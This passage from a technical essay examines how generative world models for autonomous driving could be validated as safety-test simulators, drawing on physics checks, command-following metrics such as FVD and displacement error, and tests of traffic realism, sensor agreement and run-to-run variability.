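A conventional simulator has no recording of the swerve either, but it can work out part of the answer from the braking. A tyre can push against the road only so hard, and the limit is roughly the same in every direction:

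√(a_b² + a_s²) ≤ μg

Here a_b is the braking deceleration, a_s is the sideways acceleration, g is the acceleration due to gravity and μ is the grip between tyre and road. If the tyres on this road start to slip at a deceleration of 6 m/s², then μ is about 0.6, and the car can also accelerate sideways at about 6 m/s². It moves 3 metres and misses the pedestrian. An engineer can therefore tell that world model 2 is wrong without a recording of a real swerve.

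The calculation works because grip appears in both manoeuvres and engineers can measure it in one. Flight models have many such quantities. Engineers can weigh the aircraft, measure its wing's lift in a wind tunnel and run its engines on a test stand. Conservation of momentum and energy limits what the complete model can do in conditions that nobody has flown. The tyre equation is approximate, since a tall van may tip before it slides, but engineers know about such exceptions and can test for them.

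A video model has no single tyre-grip parameter that affects both braking and swerving, and no built-in rule that conserves momentum. The survey *World Models* (2026) concludes that video models capture regularities that correlate with physical behaviour but do not enforce physical laws as hard constraints. A network might still learn a law from enough examples, so researchers have been testing whether any do.

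### Do video models learn the laws anyway?

Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024) report the clearest negative result in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*. They trained models from scratch on simulated clips of coloured balls, so that no earlier training could influence the results. In one task, a ball crossed the screen at constant speed. They gave the model three frames, had it generate the rest, and measured the ball's speed in the output.

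The largest model in this comparison, trained on 3 million clips, had an average error of 0.012 for speeds inside the training range. The measuring method alone gave an error of 0.010 on correct video. For speeds outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, about 35 times its error inside the range, and neither more data nor bigger models reliably reduced it.

The models seemed to imitate the nearest training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, one model sometimes made a slow ball reverse direction for no reason. A driving model that worked this way could replace an emergency swerve with the gentle lane change it most resembles.

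The models did much better on new cases that lay between familiar ones. They could also combine familiar events. When the training data covered 6 combinations of objects, the researchers judged 67% of clips showing new combinations to be physically abnormal. With 60 combinations, the figure fell to 10%, although that training set also contained ten times as many clips.

Large models trained on ordinary video have problems too. In *Objects in Generated Videos Are Slower Than They Appear*, Thozhiyoor, Tripathi and colleagues (2025) gave several of these models a picture of a ball above the ground and asked them to generate a video of it falling. The effective gravity in the videos ranged from 0.38 to 2.27 m/s², depending on the model, compared with 9.81 m/s² on Earth.

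A video has no fixed scale or clock, so a slow fall could be slow motion. The researchers therefore tested the models with two balls dropped at once from different heights. The heights h and fall times t must satisfy t₁²/t₂² = h₁/h₂, whatever the scale, frame rate or strength of gravity. Most of the models violated this as well. Fine-tuning one model on 100 clips partly corrected the fault, raising its effective gravity from 1.81 to 6.43 m/s².

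Asking a model for the right physics may not help. *PhysWeep* (Khanbayov and Kurban, 2026) requested particular values of gravity, friction and other quantities from three open video models, and none detectably followed the request. In one model, the result depended on the random seed, the number used to start generation. Objects fell at about 11.4 m/s² with one seed and about 7.1 m/s² with another, whichever value between 5 and 15 m/s² the researchers requested. An AI judge of realism did not help either. It gave full marks to a clip whose motion dissolved into noise and the lowest mark to a clean fall.

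These were not the newest models, the scenes were very simple and many clips were unusable, so current driving models may do better. A tester who asks for a wet road should still check that it is slippery, because it may only look wet.

The newest experiment is much more favourable to video models. In *Physical Laws without Physics Loss?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) took six models already trained on general video and trained them further on 5,206 simulated clips of a lamp hanging from a ceiling during an earthquake. The training objective included no physics term. A real pendulum takes longer to complete a wide swing than a narrow one, about 7% longer at 60° than at 10°. This effect accounted for only 0.74% of the movement in the training clips (measured as squared displacement), yet five of the six models reproduced it after seeing two seconds of a swing.

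Some of the models also generalised beyond their training data. The training lamps had effective pendulum lengths of 0.81 to 1.51 metres, and the researchers tested lengths of 0.70 and 1.76 metres. The lamps simulated by the best model, Wan, swung as if their lengths were off by a median of at most 6.3%. Copying the nearest training example would have given an error of 14–17%.

Earlier training on general video seems to be an important part of why these models could extrapolate when the ones trained on coloured balls could not. Li and colleagues also trained two models without that earlier training. Those two made about half Wan's error on ordinary validation clips, but they handled unfamiliar lengths and poses much worse. This gives some support to Waymo's argument for starting from a general-purpose model. It also means that anyone validating a simulator can't assume the model with the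 smallest error on familiar data will be the most reliable on unfamiliar data.

The positive result also has limits. Given a single frame of a lamp held at 60°, some models left it motionless in mid-air. In a separate test with a rocking block, the generated block lost only 31% of the speed it should have lost when it struck the floor. *Apple-π* (2026) reports that video models also struggle when the governing physical law changes, as when a falling object lands and slides, and do worse on real scenes than on simulated ones.

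*The Invisible Hand of Physics* (2026) found that the internal states of video models contain a readable signal of physical plausibility even when the generated video breaks physical laws, so a model with poor output may still have learned something about those laws. That signal may help developers improve the models, but a safety test has to rely on the video.

### How much physics does a driving model need?

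Driving world models such as GAIA-2 and ZYT-World take the car's motion as an input, so they don't need to calculate it. A conventional vehicle model can do that using measurements of the brakes and tyres. In the example, the vehicle model would calculate that the car moves 3 metres sideways, and the world model would only have to show the street from the new position.

This arrangement removes much of the problem for the car being tested, but not for anything else on the road. The world model must still determine whether the cyclist in the next lane wobbles, how quickly the van behind can stop and where a box falling off a lorry lands. The trouble with impacts probably matters less when a test checks only whether the car hits someone, because that test ends at contact. It matters much more if the tester wants to know how badly the person is hurt, or whether the car bounces off a kerb into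 someone else.

### Replaying held-out drives

The easiest reference to obtain is a recorded drive that the developer kept out of the training data. The tester replays this drive in the world model using the driver's real actions.

The *WorldLens* benchmark (Liang, Kong and colleagues, 2025) reconstructs three-dimensional scenes from real and generated video and compares the distances to objects. It also gives both videos to the same driving planner and measures how far apart the planned paths are. The planner comparison is especially useful because a difference in the images matters only if it changes how the software drives. A tester would need to repeat it with the system under test, which may rely on different details in the images. No model in the benchmark did well at everything, and those with the most convincing textures often violated physics.

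Replay can establish that a model renders ordinary streets and ordinary driving accurately, which is useful, but it cannot validate the model's simulation of the swerve. The pendulum results suggest that the model with the better replay score may not even be the one that simulates the swerve more accurately.

Researchers can also turn a recording into a reference for a manoeuvre that nobody made by changing the viewpoint. *Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* (2026) examines models that predict which parts of the space around the car are filled. For 1,350 test cases, it recalculates the recorded future as seen from a car on another path. However, other road users still move exactly as they did in the recording.

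That is a fair assumption for a short time. Zhang and colleagues limit their version of it to about a second after the car's action changes, because drivers need roughly that long to react. The pedestrian example is at the edge of this range. If the recorded driver braked after half a second, the swerving car has behaved differently for a second and a half by the time it reaches the pedestrian, who may have jumped back. If a parked van hid part of the next lane from the recording camera, changing the viewpoint will not reveal what was there.

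### Staging the event on a track

On a test track, engineers can repeat nearly the same event many times and vary the car's action. They could pull a foam dummy across the road, have the car brake in ten runs and swerve in ten more, then start the world model from the opening frames of each run. They would compare the simulated and real runs on how far the car moved sideways, when it passed the dummy and whether it hit the dummy. Track testing is the only substitute that supplies real outcomes for alternative actions in a chosen event.

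However, the dummy moves along its rail whatever the car does, so the test doesn't show how a person would respond. A track also looks very different from a city street. A model could fail on the track because its training data contained few empty stretches of tarmac, or pass there and fail on a street with parked cars and shop windows.

Another difficulty is the number of track tests needed. Kang and colleagues found that their models interpolated much better than they extrapolated, which suggests placing track tests at the edges of the range the developer wants to cover. Testing every combination of a high and a low value for five quantities, such as the car's speed, the pedestrian's speed, the distance between them, the grip and the sharpness of the swerve, takes 2⁵ = 32 tests. Ten quantities take 1,024. Repeating runs and waiting for rain would add more time.

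### Comparing with a physics simulator

A physics simulator can supply many alternative outcomes without endangering anyone. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) used CARLA to build a dataset with thirteen futures for each starting moment. In one, an expert driving program continues as normal. In the other twelve, the car accelerates, brakes, steers left or steers right, each at three strengths, for 2.5 seconds. The researchers kept 606 complete sets from 24,116 attempted runs. A tester could start a world model from each starting moment and check whether its thirteen futures differ from one another as CARLA's do.

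Even here, the comparison isn't exact. Khanzada and colleagues reran each route from the beginning instead of restoring a saved state, so they do not claim that every hidden detail was identical. They also state that they draw no conclusions about causal effects in the real world.

CARLA's images also look like a video game, so a world model trained on real streets may handle them badly for reasons unrelated to physics. The tester could instead rebuild a real street in the simulator and compare only the movements, but would then have to check that the rebuilt street matches the real one.

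CARLA would need validating first, like the engineering simulators that the FAA accepts as a reference. It would be a good reference for a particular car's swerve only after someone had checked its simulated tyres and brakes against that car's. Even without that check, a large disagreement between CARLA and the world model is a useful warning that one of them is wrong. Agreement is much weaker evidence that they are right, and almost no evidence that the world model simulates pedestrians and other drivers correctly, because CARLA's follow rules that programmers wrote.

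### Measuring brakes and sensors

Engineers can also measure individual quantities on real equipment and compare them with the generated video. If the world model itself simulates the car's movement, they could command full braking, calculate the deceleration from the way the lane markings approach, and compare it with the deceleration measured on a test track. They could also photograph a test pattern with a real camera and check whether generated images show similar blur and noise.

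The measuring method also needs to be checked. Khanbayov and Kurban first ran theirs on video from an ordinary simulator with known settings. The slope between true and measured values was 1.0001, and a perfect method would give 1. The failures they found are therefore very unlikely to come from the method.

The two-ball test has an equivalent in driving. At the same constant deceleration, braking distance increases with the square of the speed, so a car braking from 20 metres per second should travel four times as far as one braking from 10. Testers may not know the scale of the generated scene, but this ratio doesn't depend on it.

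Oefinger and colleagues propose checking world models against measured physical dynamics, but they did not do this when they tried their method on two driving models. The check would be a sensible priority because the measurements are inexpensive and equations can predict the results. However, accurate braking and realistic camera noise can't show that a child steps out at a realistic moment, or that the complete simulation produces the correct test result.

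### Adding bad driving to the training data

Another approach is to fill the action-coverage gap instead of testing across it. For *ReSim*, Yang, Chitta and colleagues (2025) trained a world model on about 4 million clips of driving video from the web and 85,000 real clips with recorded actions, then added 88,000 clips from CARLA. A competent program drives in some of the CARLA clips. In others the steering and speed are random, which produces many of the crashes and off-road trips that real recordings lack.

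The researchers measured how far the movement in generated video departed from the commanded path, using 540 real drives from a Waymo dataset that the model had not seen. Lower scores are better, and real video scored 0.58 rather than zero because the measurement is imperfect. Vista, an earlier world model, scored 1.89. ReSim scored 1.18 without the CARLA clips and 0.86 with them, so the bad driving in the simulator improved how the model handled good driving on real streets.

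Yang and colleagues had no real outcomes to compare with for hazardous actions, so they asked people which model's video looked more realistic and followed the path better. People preferred ReSim. This is encouraging, but most people have seen few real cars leave the road at speed, so they are poor judges of whether a car would have stopped before the ditch.

The added data also carry CARLA's assumptions. If CARLA's cars grip the road too well, ReSim may generate swerves that succeed too often, and its realistic images would make the error harder to notice. A tester could also no longer use CARLA as an independent reference, because a model trained on CARLA's crashes would tend to produce similar results.

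### Was traffic ever known physics?

A defender of world models could reply that this asks for something no simulator has provided. Engineers have equations for the physics of tyres but not for how a startled cyclist reacts. In *CRAFT* (2026), a method for training driving software, the surrounding vehicles follow a convenient rule in which they keep doing what they were doing for a short time, then ease off the throttle and brake. Real drivers may instead brake late, accelerate or swerve, and a model trained on millions of real encounters could well imitate them better than this rule does.

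The reply is right about traffic. A regulator that demands evidence of realistic pedestrians from a world model should demand it from older simulators too, and should not treat their scripted traffic as ground truth. But the reply does not apply to the parts of the simulation governed by known physics. In a hand-built simulator, a bad rule for pedestrians does not affect its tyre and camera models.

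A written rule is also useful when it is wrong, because a tester can change it. Suppose the swerving car misses the pedestrian, enters the next lane 12 metres ahead of a van travelling at the same 15 metres per second, and brakes hard. If the van can brake equally hard, it closes the gap by 15 metres for every second its driver takes to react, so it hits the car if the driver takes longer than 12 / 15 = 0.8 seconds. The tester can report that the software passes only if the van driver reacts within 0.8 seconds, and readers who know that drivers typically need about a second can see that the pass is weak evidence of safety.

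A world model has no setting for reaction time. The tester could generate the scene 100 times and find that the van stops in 90 of them, but that figure depends on training recordings in which nobody swerved around a pedestrian. A better test would be to measure the van driver's reaction time in the generated videos and compare it with real drivers' reaction times. Suitable recordings probably exist, because other drivers often cut in front of the cars that collect the data, even if those cars rarely cut in front of anyone.

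## Does the generated world respond correctly to what the vehicle does?

In the tests published so far, generated worlds don't respond reliably to what the vehicle does. Most driving world models that outsiders can run move the scene in roughly the commanded direction, but after a few seconds the car in the video is often several metres from where the command should have put it. The usual score for generated video doesn't measure this error, because it compares the video with real footage and not with the command.

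### What a video distance measures

That score is the Fréchet Video Distance (FVD). Researchers pass a set of real clips and a set of generated clips through I3D, a network trained to recognise actions in video. I3D turns each clip into a list of numbers, called features, that summarise it. For each set, the researchers calculate the average μ of the features and their covariance Σ, which describes how they vary. Then

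FVD = |μ_r − μ_g|² + Tr(Σ_r + Σ_g − 2(Σ_r Σ_g)^½)

where r stands for real, g for generated, and Tr for the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A lower score is better, and two sets with the same average and covariance score zero.

This formula does not include the command. Suppose a tester commands 100 left turns and 100 right turns, and the model produces 200 flawless videos in which the car always turns the wrong way. The set still contains 100 turns in each direction, so its FVD is as good as if every turn had been correct.

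FVD is also insensitive to errors in motion. According to *On the Content Bias in Fréchet Video Distance* (2024), it rises only slightly when the motion in a video is badly corrupted. Researchers could even lower FVD drastically by selecting carefully from a large set of generated videos that contained no motion. The paper attributes this to FVD's features, which come from I3D, a classifier trained on videos whose content often matters more than their motion. *What Does Fréchet Distance Measure?* (2026) supports this explanation. When frames are distorted so that the video flickers, the distance computed from I3D features reflects the changed appearance more than the flicker, while the distance computed from features of a newer network, VideoMAE-v2, reflects the flicker more.

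Better features help with flicker, but the 200 wrong turns would still get a perfect score.

### Recovering the path from the video

A generated video has no record of the car's path, so researchers use a second network to estimate it from how the scene moves. In *ACT-Bench*, Arai, Ishihara and colleagues (2024) trained such an estimator on four-second clips of real driving for which they knew the car's path. It assigns each clip one of nine manoeuvres, such as "curving to left" or "stopping", and estimates the car's position at a series of moments.

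Their benchmark contains 2,286 pairs of an opening video and a commanded path. The world model continues the video for 4.4 seconds, and the estimator recovers what the car did. The researchers then calculate how often the recognised manoeuvre matches the command, and the average displacement error (ADE):

ADE = (1/T) Σ |p_t − q_t|

Here p_t is the commanded position at moment t, q_t is the recovered position, and T is the number of moments. The final displacement error is the distance between the two positions at the last moment. If the command is to drive straight at 10 metres per second and the generated car drives at only 9, it is 1, 2, 3 and 4 metres behind after 1, 2, 3 and 4 seconds. Its ADE over those four moments is 2.5 metres, and its final error is 4 metres. A car that kept the right speed but drifted sideways by the same amounts would get the same scores, even though it would have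 left its lane.

Arai and colleagues tested Vista, a leading open model at the time, and their own model, Terra. The vehicle carried out the commanded manoeuvre in 30.72% of Vista's videos and 44.11% of Terra's. The average displacement error was 4.50 metres for Vista and 3.98 metres for Terra. Vista tended to straighten curves. It may have been at a disadvantage because it accepts a new command only once per round of generation, whereas Terra accepts one for every frame.

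An error of this size could easily change a verdict. In the earlier pedestrian example, Version B of the driving software wrongly passed because the generated scene moved 20% too little. Over the 3.5 seconds the car takes to stop, this fault gives an ADE of about 4.4 metres.

### The admissibility ladder

Oefinger and colleagues at the Technical University of Munich propose five levels of evidence for world models used as simulators. A model must satisfy each level before it can reach the next.

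| Level | What the developer has to show | What a simulated verdict is then worth |
|---|---|---|
| L0: generation quality | The video looks realistic and stable | Nothing |
| L1: action-robust | Different commands produce correspondingly different videos | Nothing yet, because the responses may be physically wrong |
| L2: envelope-declared | Responses hold up against real behaviour within declared conditions and for a declared length of time, and the system refuses anything else | It is valid within those limits |
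| L3: failure-attributable | Testers can tell the simulator's failures from the driving software's | Failures outside the limits can be explained, but verdicts there still don't count |
| L4: verdict-transfer-validated | Within the limits, good results in simulation predict good results in reality | It counts as evidence of safety |

Realistic video is only the ladder's entry requirement. L1 is still undemanding, because a model passes if it matches the commanded manoeuvre significantly more often than chance. With eight possible manoeuvres, chance is 12.5%, so a model could fail to follow most commands and still pass.

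The order of the top two levels is also debatable. A developer could measure how well simulated results predict real ones without a method for explaining failures outside the declared limits. Oefinger and colleagues call the ladder an initial proposal and leave open whether its levels are sufficient and in the right order.

### Vista against Epona

In July 2026 they tried the lower levels on Vista and on Epona, a 2025 model. They used 400 clips, 50 for each of eight manoeuvres, and the ACT-Bench estimator.

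| Measure | Vista | Epona |
|---|---|---|
| FVD (lower is better) | 151.3 | 159.4 |
| FVD with VideoMAE-v2 features (lower is better) | 51.6 | 86.1 |
| Fréchet distance between sets of paths (lower is better) | 2.72 | 2.59 |
| Share of videos with the commanded manoeuvre | 0.33 | 0.54 |
| Average displacement error | 4.56 m | 2.35 m |
| Share of videos ending within 3 m of the commanded endpoint | 0.08 | 0.28 |
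| Longest tested time with an average error of at most 1.8 m | 1.6 s | 3.2 s |

Vista produced better video than Epona but followed commands less well. Its lead in FVD is only about 5% and might be chance, but the lead is much larger when FVD is computed with VideoMAE-v2 features. FVD's insensitivity to motion therefore doesn't explain why the models rank differently on video quality and command following. Epona's lead of 0.21 in the share of manoeuvres followed is also unlikely to be chance, because with 400 clips each share is uncertain by about 0.05.

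Epona was almost perfect on curves and at constant speed, but both models were poor at starting and stopping. This is a serious weakness in a simulator for safety tests, because many emergencies end with the car braking to a stop.

The limit of 1.8 metres is too lenient to show that the car stays in its lane, although Oefinger and colleagues take it to show this. They chose it because it is half the width of an American lane. But ADE averages the error over the whole path so far, and this average grew roughly in proportion to time, so the error at the end of the path is about twice the average. After 3.2 seconds Epona's average error was about 1.7 metres, so its car was typically about 3.4 metres from the commanded position, nearly a full lane width. Some of that distance may lie along the road, but a car 1.8 metres wide in the middle of a 3.6-metre lane has only 0.9 metres to spare on either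 side.

Even by the lenient measure, the time limits are short. In the pedestrian example, Version A takes 3 seconds to stop and Version B takes 3.5. Vista would exceed the limit before either car had stopped, and Epona would exceed it before Version B had stopped.

The researchers point out several weaknesses in their comparison:

- They scored Vista on videos released with ACT-Bench but generated Epona's themselves, using an adapter to convert the commands.
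- The two models differ in design, training data and size, so the experiment can't show why their rankings reversed.
- Some boundaries between manoeuvres are vague, which may have lowered both models' scores for starting and stopping.
- They compared the generated paths with the commands and not with the measured movement of a real car.

The last point matters most for approval. If the command were to stop a car within 5 metres from a speed of 15 metres per second, a model that showed the car doing so would get a perfect score, although no ordinary car can brake that hard. The experiment therefore covers only part of L2. It also provides little evidence about the action-coverage gap, because ACT-Bench takes its paths from recorded driving.

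### How accurate is the measuring network?

The estimator is also a learned network, and its errors affect the world model's score. A developer could fail a good world model because the estimator made errors on its videos, or pass a bad one because the estimator inferred a normal path from unclear images. The estimator therefore needs validating before anyone uses its results.

Oefinger and colleagues ran the estimator on real clips and found an average error of 0.77 metres. It classified the manoeuvre correctly about 94% of the time. They warn that differences of around 0.77 metres between models are not meaningful. Epona's lead over Vista is 2.2 metres, which is large enough to be fairly reliable.

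The estimator is less suitable for checking the 1.8-metre limit, because its own error is 43% of that tolerance. A common engineering rule of thumb is that an instrument should be at least four times as accurate as the tolerance it checks, so the smallest tolerance this estimator could check is about 3.1 metres. If it gives an average error of 1.8 metres, the true figure could be between about 1.0 and 2.6 metres.

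Near misses need much finer measurements. In the earlier example, Version C of the driving software needed 31 metres to stop and would just hit a pedestrian 30 metres away. On real clips of cars coming to a stop, Arai and colleagues found that the estimator's figure for the car's final position was off by 1.41 metres on average. That error is larger than the one-metre margin in the example, so the estimator cannot reliably show whether a generated car stopped before reaching the pedestrian. Averaging over many clips might still reveal that a world model tends to stop cars too early, but only if the estimator doesn't also tend to place the stopping point too early.

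All these figures come from real video. The estimator could be less accurate on generated video, where lane markings may blur or shift, and there is no true path to check it against. Engineers could check the estimator on simulator videos with known paths, as Khanbayov and Kurban did for gravity. They could then add the kinds of faults that world models produce to those videos and see how quickly the estimator's accuracy falls.

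A geometric method, which tracks points in the scene from frame to frame, would provide a partly independent check. Arai and colleagues compared their learned estimator with one such method, DROID-SLAM, which had a much larger average error overall (7.52 metres against 0.81). But for stationary cars, DROID-SLAM's error was only 0.06 metres, against 0.76 for the learned estimator. If two methods with such different weaknesses gave similar paths, the measurement would be more convincing.

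Geometric methods sometimes fail completely on generated video. *DrivingGen* (Zhou, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tried three of them on 20 videos from Vista, and each failed on three or four. Dropping those videos would have made the worst models look better, because very poor videos are the most likely to make the method fail. *DrivingGen* instead assumed that the car continued at its last known speed, with small random changes in direction, which gave a path for every video.

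That is reasonable for ranking models but would be a bad rule for approving them. If the command was to drive straight at a constant speed, the assumption gives nearly the right path no matter how bad the video is. In an approval test, a video should count as a failure if nobody can recover the vehicle's path from it.

The choice of method and test clips also affects the numbers a great deal. These are the results for Vista in three studies:

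| Study | FVD | Average displacement error |
|---|---|---|
| Oefinger and colleagues, nuScenes clips | 151.3 | 4.56 m |
| Zhou and colleagues, clips from five driving datasets | 392.8 | 19.70 m |
| Seo, Seo and colleagues (2026), in *BirdDreams*, nuScenes clips | 407.8 | 6.65 m |
| The same study, clips from NVIDIA's PhysicalAI-AV dataset | 341.2 | 9.65 m |

The largest displacement error is partly due to longer videos, because Zhou and colleagues generated 100 frames where ACT-Bench uses 44. A regulation that required only "an average displacement error below 2 metres" would therefore mean very little. It would also have to specify the test conditions, as the FAA's tables do, and the measuring method.

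Seo and colleagues reduce one source of error by recovering the path from both the real and the generated video of each drive. Mistakes the method makes in both partly cancel out. This works only if somebody drove the commanded path, so it can't help with maneuvers that nobody performed, such as a swerve that isn't in the recorded drives.

### Have newer models improved?

Vista dates from 2024, and several newer models follow commands better. BirdDreams, which researchers from NVIDIA and the Korean university KAIST published in November 2026, generates a camera video together with a simple map-like view from above. The overhead view has a fixed scale, so the system can calculate how the scene should shift and turn as the car follows its commanded path. The network uses this calculation as a guide and predicts how the other vehicles move.

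Seo and colleagues compared it with five other models on two datasets. All the models received the path that the real car had driven.

| Model | PhysicalAI-AV: FVD | PhysicalAI-AV: ADE | nuScenes: FVD | nuScenes: ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BirdDreams | 238.9 | 3.83 m | 294.0 | 3.42 m |
| OmniDreams (a version without a map) | 271.5 | 5.88 m | 343.1 | 5.38 m |
| GEM | 336.1 | 6.59 m | 386.1 | 5.55 m |
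| Vista | 341.2 | 9.65 m | 407.8 | 6.65 m |
| DrivingDojo | 410.3 | 9.87 m | 406.8 | 3.81 m |
| UniFuture | 608.0 | 10.33 m | 349.2 | 4.28 m |

On PhysicalAI-AV, FVD and ADE rank the six models in the same order, so the reversal between Vista and Epona is not a general rule. On nuScenes, however, DrivingDojo has the second-best ADE and the second-worst FVD. Models with better images often follow commands better too, but an assessor can't rely on this.

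BirdDreams reduced the error of the OmniDreams version by about 35% on both datasets, but the remaining error is about the width of a lane.

*Do Occupancy World Models Really Follow Actions?* describes ReCast, another model that builds the geometry of the car's movement into its predictions. The paper's benchmark separates ordinary paths from rare ones and from paths unlike any in the training data. ReCast was only competitive on the standard test, and its gains were clearest on the unfamiliar paths, which a safety test needs most.

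*CausalDrive* (Yan, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) presents a model that generates 12.4 frames per second, fast enough for a person to drive in it. In the paper's tests, the model followed commanded paths better than Vista and GEM, and a slower version did slightly better still. A model simplified to run faster may respond slightly differently, so an authority would have to test the exact version that the developer uses.

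Other recent gains are smaller. *CtrlWAM* (2026) describes a model that generates a video and the car's path together. The path recovered from the video differed from the generated path by 0.513 metres on average, compared with 0.538 metres for the version the model improves on. This 2.5-centimetre improvement is hard to interpret without knowing the error of the network that recovered the path.

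Commercial models such as Wayve's GAIA-4 and the Waymo World Model may well do better than any of these. Oefinger and colleagues chose only from models with published weights, because outside researchers need a model they can run. To assess a commercial model, an authority would need access to it, because results for Vista or BirdDreams are weak evidence of how it performs.

### Do other road users react plausibly?

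A world model can move the test car correctly and still generate the wrong behavior for other vehicles. In one test, Arai and colleagues commanded the car to slow down and stop behind another vehicle. The vehicle in front also stopped, although no command had been given for it to do so. They call this "causal misalignment". A likely explanation is that cars in recorded traffic often stop because the car in front has stopped, so the network learns that the two events go together without learning which causes the other.

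This fault could let unsafe driving software pass a test. If the software wrongly accelerates towards the car ahead, and the model makes that car accelerate too, the gap stays open and the test records no collision.

Road users can also disappear. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a car should have cut in ahead of the test vehicle. Vista removed the car, while another model, DrivingWorld, left it in its original lane. Both videos looked fluent. Zhou and colleagues had an AI model judge whether each disappearance was natural, for instance because a bus had hidden the object. About 13% of Vista's videos on recorded drives contained an unnatural disappearance, compared with about 3% for the commercial video generator Kling. If a pedestrian vanishes, the test can't show whether the driving software would have hit them. The AI judge is another measuring network and needs its own validation.

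Yan and colleagues tested reactions more directly by making the car force its way into another lane and counting how often the neighbouring vehicles slowed down. They slowed down 82% of the time in CausalDrive and 12.5% of the time in Vista.

The 82% figure comes from runs with a text prompt for "Polite" traffic. It shows that the prompt works, but not that the traffic is realistic, because the researchers give no rate for human drivers in the same situation. They also seem to count every failure to yield as a false collision, since the two rates add to 100% for each model. Some real drivers don't yield, and a simulator in which everyone did would make aggressive driving software look safer than it is. A tester would need to know how often real drivers yield at each distance and speed, and check that the model reproduces those rates.

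People can judge part of the generated world's response by eye. Seo and colleagues showed 25 participants pairs of videos, one from BirdDreams and one from a version of OmniDreams, in which the car departed from its recorded path. Both models received the same map of the road. Participants judged the traffic more realistic in BirdDreams in 57% of 375 comparisons and in OmniDreams in 24%. The rest were ties.

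BirdDreams is probably the better model of traffic, but the experiment doesn't show how good it is. Participants compared the two models with each other, not with real traffic, and could report faults only in the video they rejected. They reported a missing reaction in BirdDreams in 11% of all comparisons, or almost half of those it lost.

Absolute scores are much less favourable. For the WorldLens benchmark, Liang and colleagues had ten annotators rate videos from several models released between 2023 and 2025, and the average scores were about 2 to 3 out of 10. The best score for behavioural safety, meaning that traffic behaves predictably and avoids collisions, was 2.59. The comparison included none of the newer models above.

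### Driving a whole route

Errors in the car's movement, the images and the traffic combine when driving software controls the car. Liang and colleagues connected existing driving software to five generative simulators. When the software's plans were scored without moving the car, they achieved 71–79% on a combined measure of safety, progress and comfort. When the software drove the car, it completed only 7–14% of the route on average before it collided, left the road or timed out. Yan and colleagues later reported 17.5% for CausalDrive on the same kind of measure.

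These results are a strong reason not to validate a world model only by replaying recorded drives. They don't show how much of the failure the simulators caused, because the driving software may also have been poor. To find out, researchers would need to run the same software on matching routes in reality or in a well-validated conventional simulator. That would begin to supply the evidence required at L3.

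### Do camera and lidar agree?

None of these studies reports a test of whether generated camera images and lidar readings agree. Zhou and colleagues used only a forward-facing camera and left lidar for future work. BirdDreams and CausalDrive also generate only a front view. The Waymo World Model produces both kinds of data, but Waymo's announcement includes no figures for how well they match.

The closest published evidence on whether generated camera and lidar data agree comes from cameras pointing in different directions. WorldLens tests for matching details where neighbouring camera views overlap, and Liang and colleagues report scores of 186 to 390 for six models, compared with a reference value of 571. If models have trouble keeping two cameras consistent, an assessor shouldn't assume that they keep cameras and lidar consistent.

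A mismatch between generated sensor readings could change how the driving software behaves. If the generated lidar lags the camera by a tenth of a second while the vehicle travels at 15 metres per second, their readings of the distance to a stationary pedestrian will differ by 1.5 metres. Software that combines the readings might brake late or treat the pedestrian as two objects, and the tester would see the failure without knowing its cause.

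Engineers could check whether the generated lidar and camera data line up by projecting the lidar points onto the camera image and measuring how far the outlines of cars and people are from the points that should fall on them. They would have to do the same with recordings from the real vehicle, because real sensors don't line up perfectly either. They could then base the tolerance on the size of the real mismatch.

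## Can a simulator that gives a different result each time be held to a tolerance?

It can, if the tolerance applies to a set of runs rather than a single run. A flight simulator produces nearly the same trace whenever someone repeats a test, so the FAA can compare one run with one recording. A world model may generate a different rollout each time, even from the same opening frames and actions. Its average result can be right even when many individual results are badly wrong.

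### What aviation gets from repeatability

A flight simulator calculates the aircraft's motion from fixed equations. Given the same starting state and control inputs, it should move the same way every time, apart from small timing differences and wear in its moving parts. Many simulators can also fly a test automatically, which removes the pilot's inconsistency.

This makes the yearly tests informative. If this year's pitch response differs from the one in the Master Qualification Test Guide, something in the simulator has changed, and engineers can look for the cause. In its guidance on testing the platform's motion, the FAA calls the first measurement a "footprint", which later measurements can be checked against. The FAA also generally lets a simulator qualified before 31 May 2016 keep its original standards as long as it still meets them, including the results recorded in its guide.

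If a world model gives a different result next year, the developer may have changed the network, or the random numbers may just have been different.

A simulator can be repeatable without being accurate. *On Determinism of Game Engines used for Simulation-based Autonomous Vehicle Verification* (Chance, Ghobrial and colleagues, 2021) uses "precision" for how closely repeated runs agree with each other and "accuracy" for how closely their average agrees with reality. In the earlier pedestrian example, a simulator that wrongly showed Version B stopping at the same safe distance every time would be perfectly precise, but testers who relied on it could approve a dangerous car.

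### Why a world model's results vary

Random sampling is the most obvious reason results differ between runs. Models such as GAIA-2 start from random noise, so different noise produces a different video. The effect can be large enough to change how fast objects fall, as it did in Khanbayov and Kurban's tests.

Because computers round, the same calculation can also give different results if the order of the steps changes. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant figures and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. If it starts with the 100, it rounds 100.4 down to 100, does so again and ends with 100. If it adds the small numbers first, it gets 100.8 and rounds up to 101. Real computers keep far more figures, but the order still matters. Chance and colleagues point out that the same program on the same hardware repeats the same rounding error if it works in the same order. However, a graphics processor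 shares the work among many cores, and the order in which they finish may change between runs.

Such differences start out tiny, but they can grow because a world model continues from its own output. If each half-second round of generation doubled a difference, one micrometre would become about a metre in ten seconds. Mistakes in the images accumulate in the same way. Yan and colleagues try to limit this by making their model continue from its own flawed frames during training, so that it learns to recover. This is sensible, but a model trained to return to normal-looking traffic might also make a scene look normal when it should look strange.

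The remaining cause is real uncertainty about what other people will do. A cyclist who hears a car behind may stay on course or swerve, and even a perfect simulator could not predict which from the opening frames.

| Cause of variation | How testers could measure it | Does it belong in the results? |
|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | Change only the seed | Only where it represents real uncertainty |
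| Differences between computers | Keep the seed and change the computer | No |
| Accumulated error | Restart from real frames partway through and see whether the spread shrinks | No |
| Other people's choices | Compare with how much people vary in recordings of similar situations | Yes |

Testers cannot fully separate these causes by changing the seed, because the model also uses random sampling to represent uncertainty about people. If the cyclist swerves in 20 runs out of 100, the swerves may reflect how cyclists behave or may be noise, and only recordings of real cyclists can help testers decide which.

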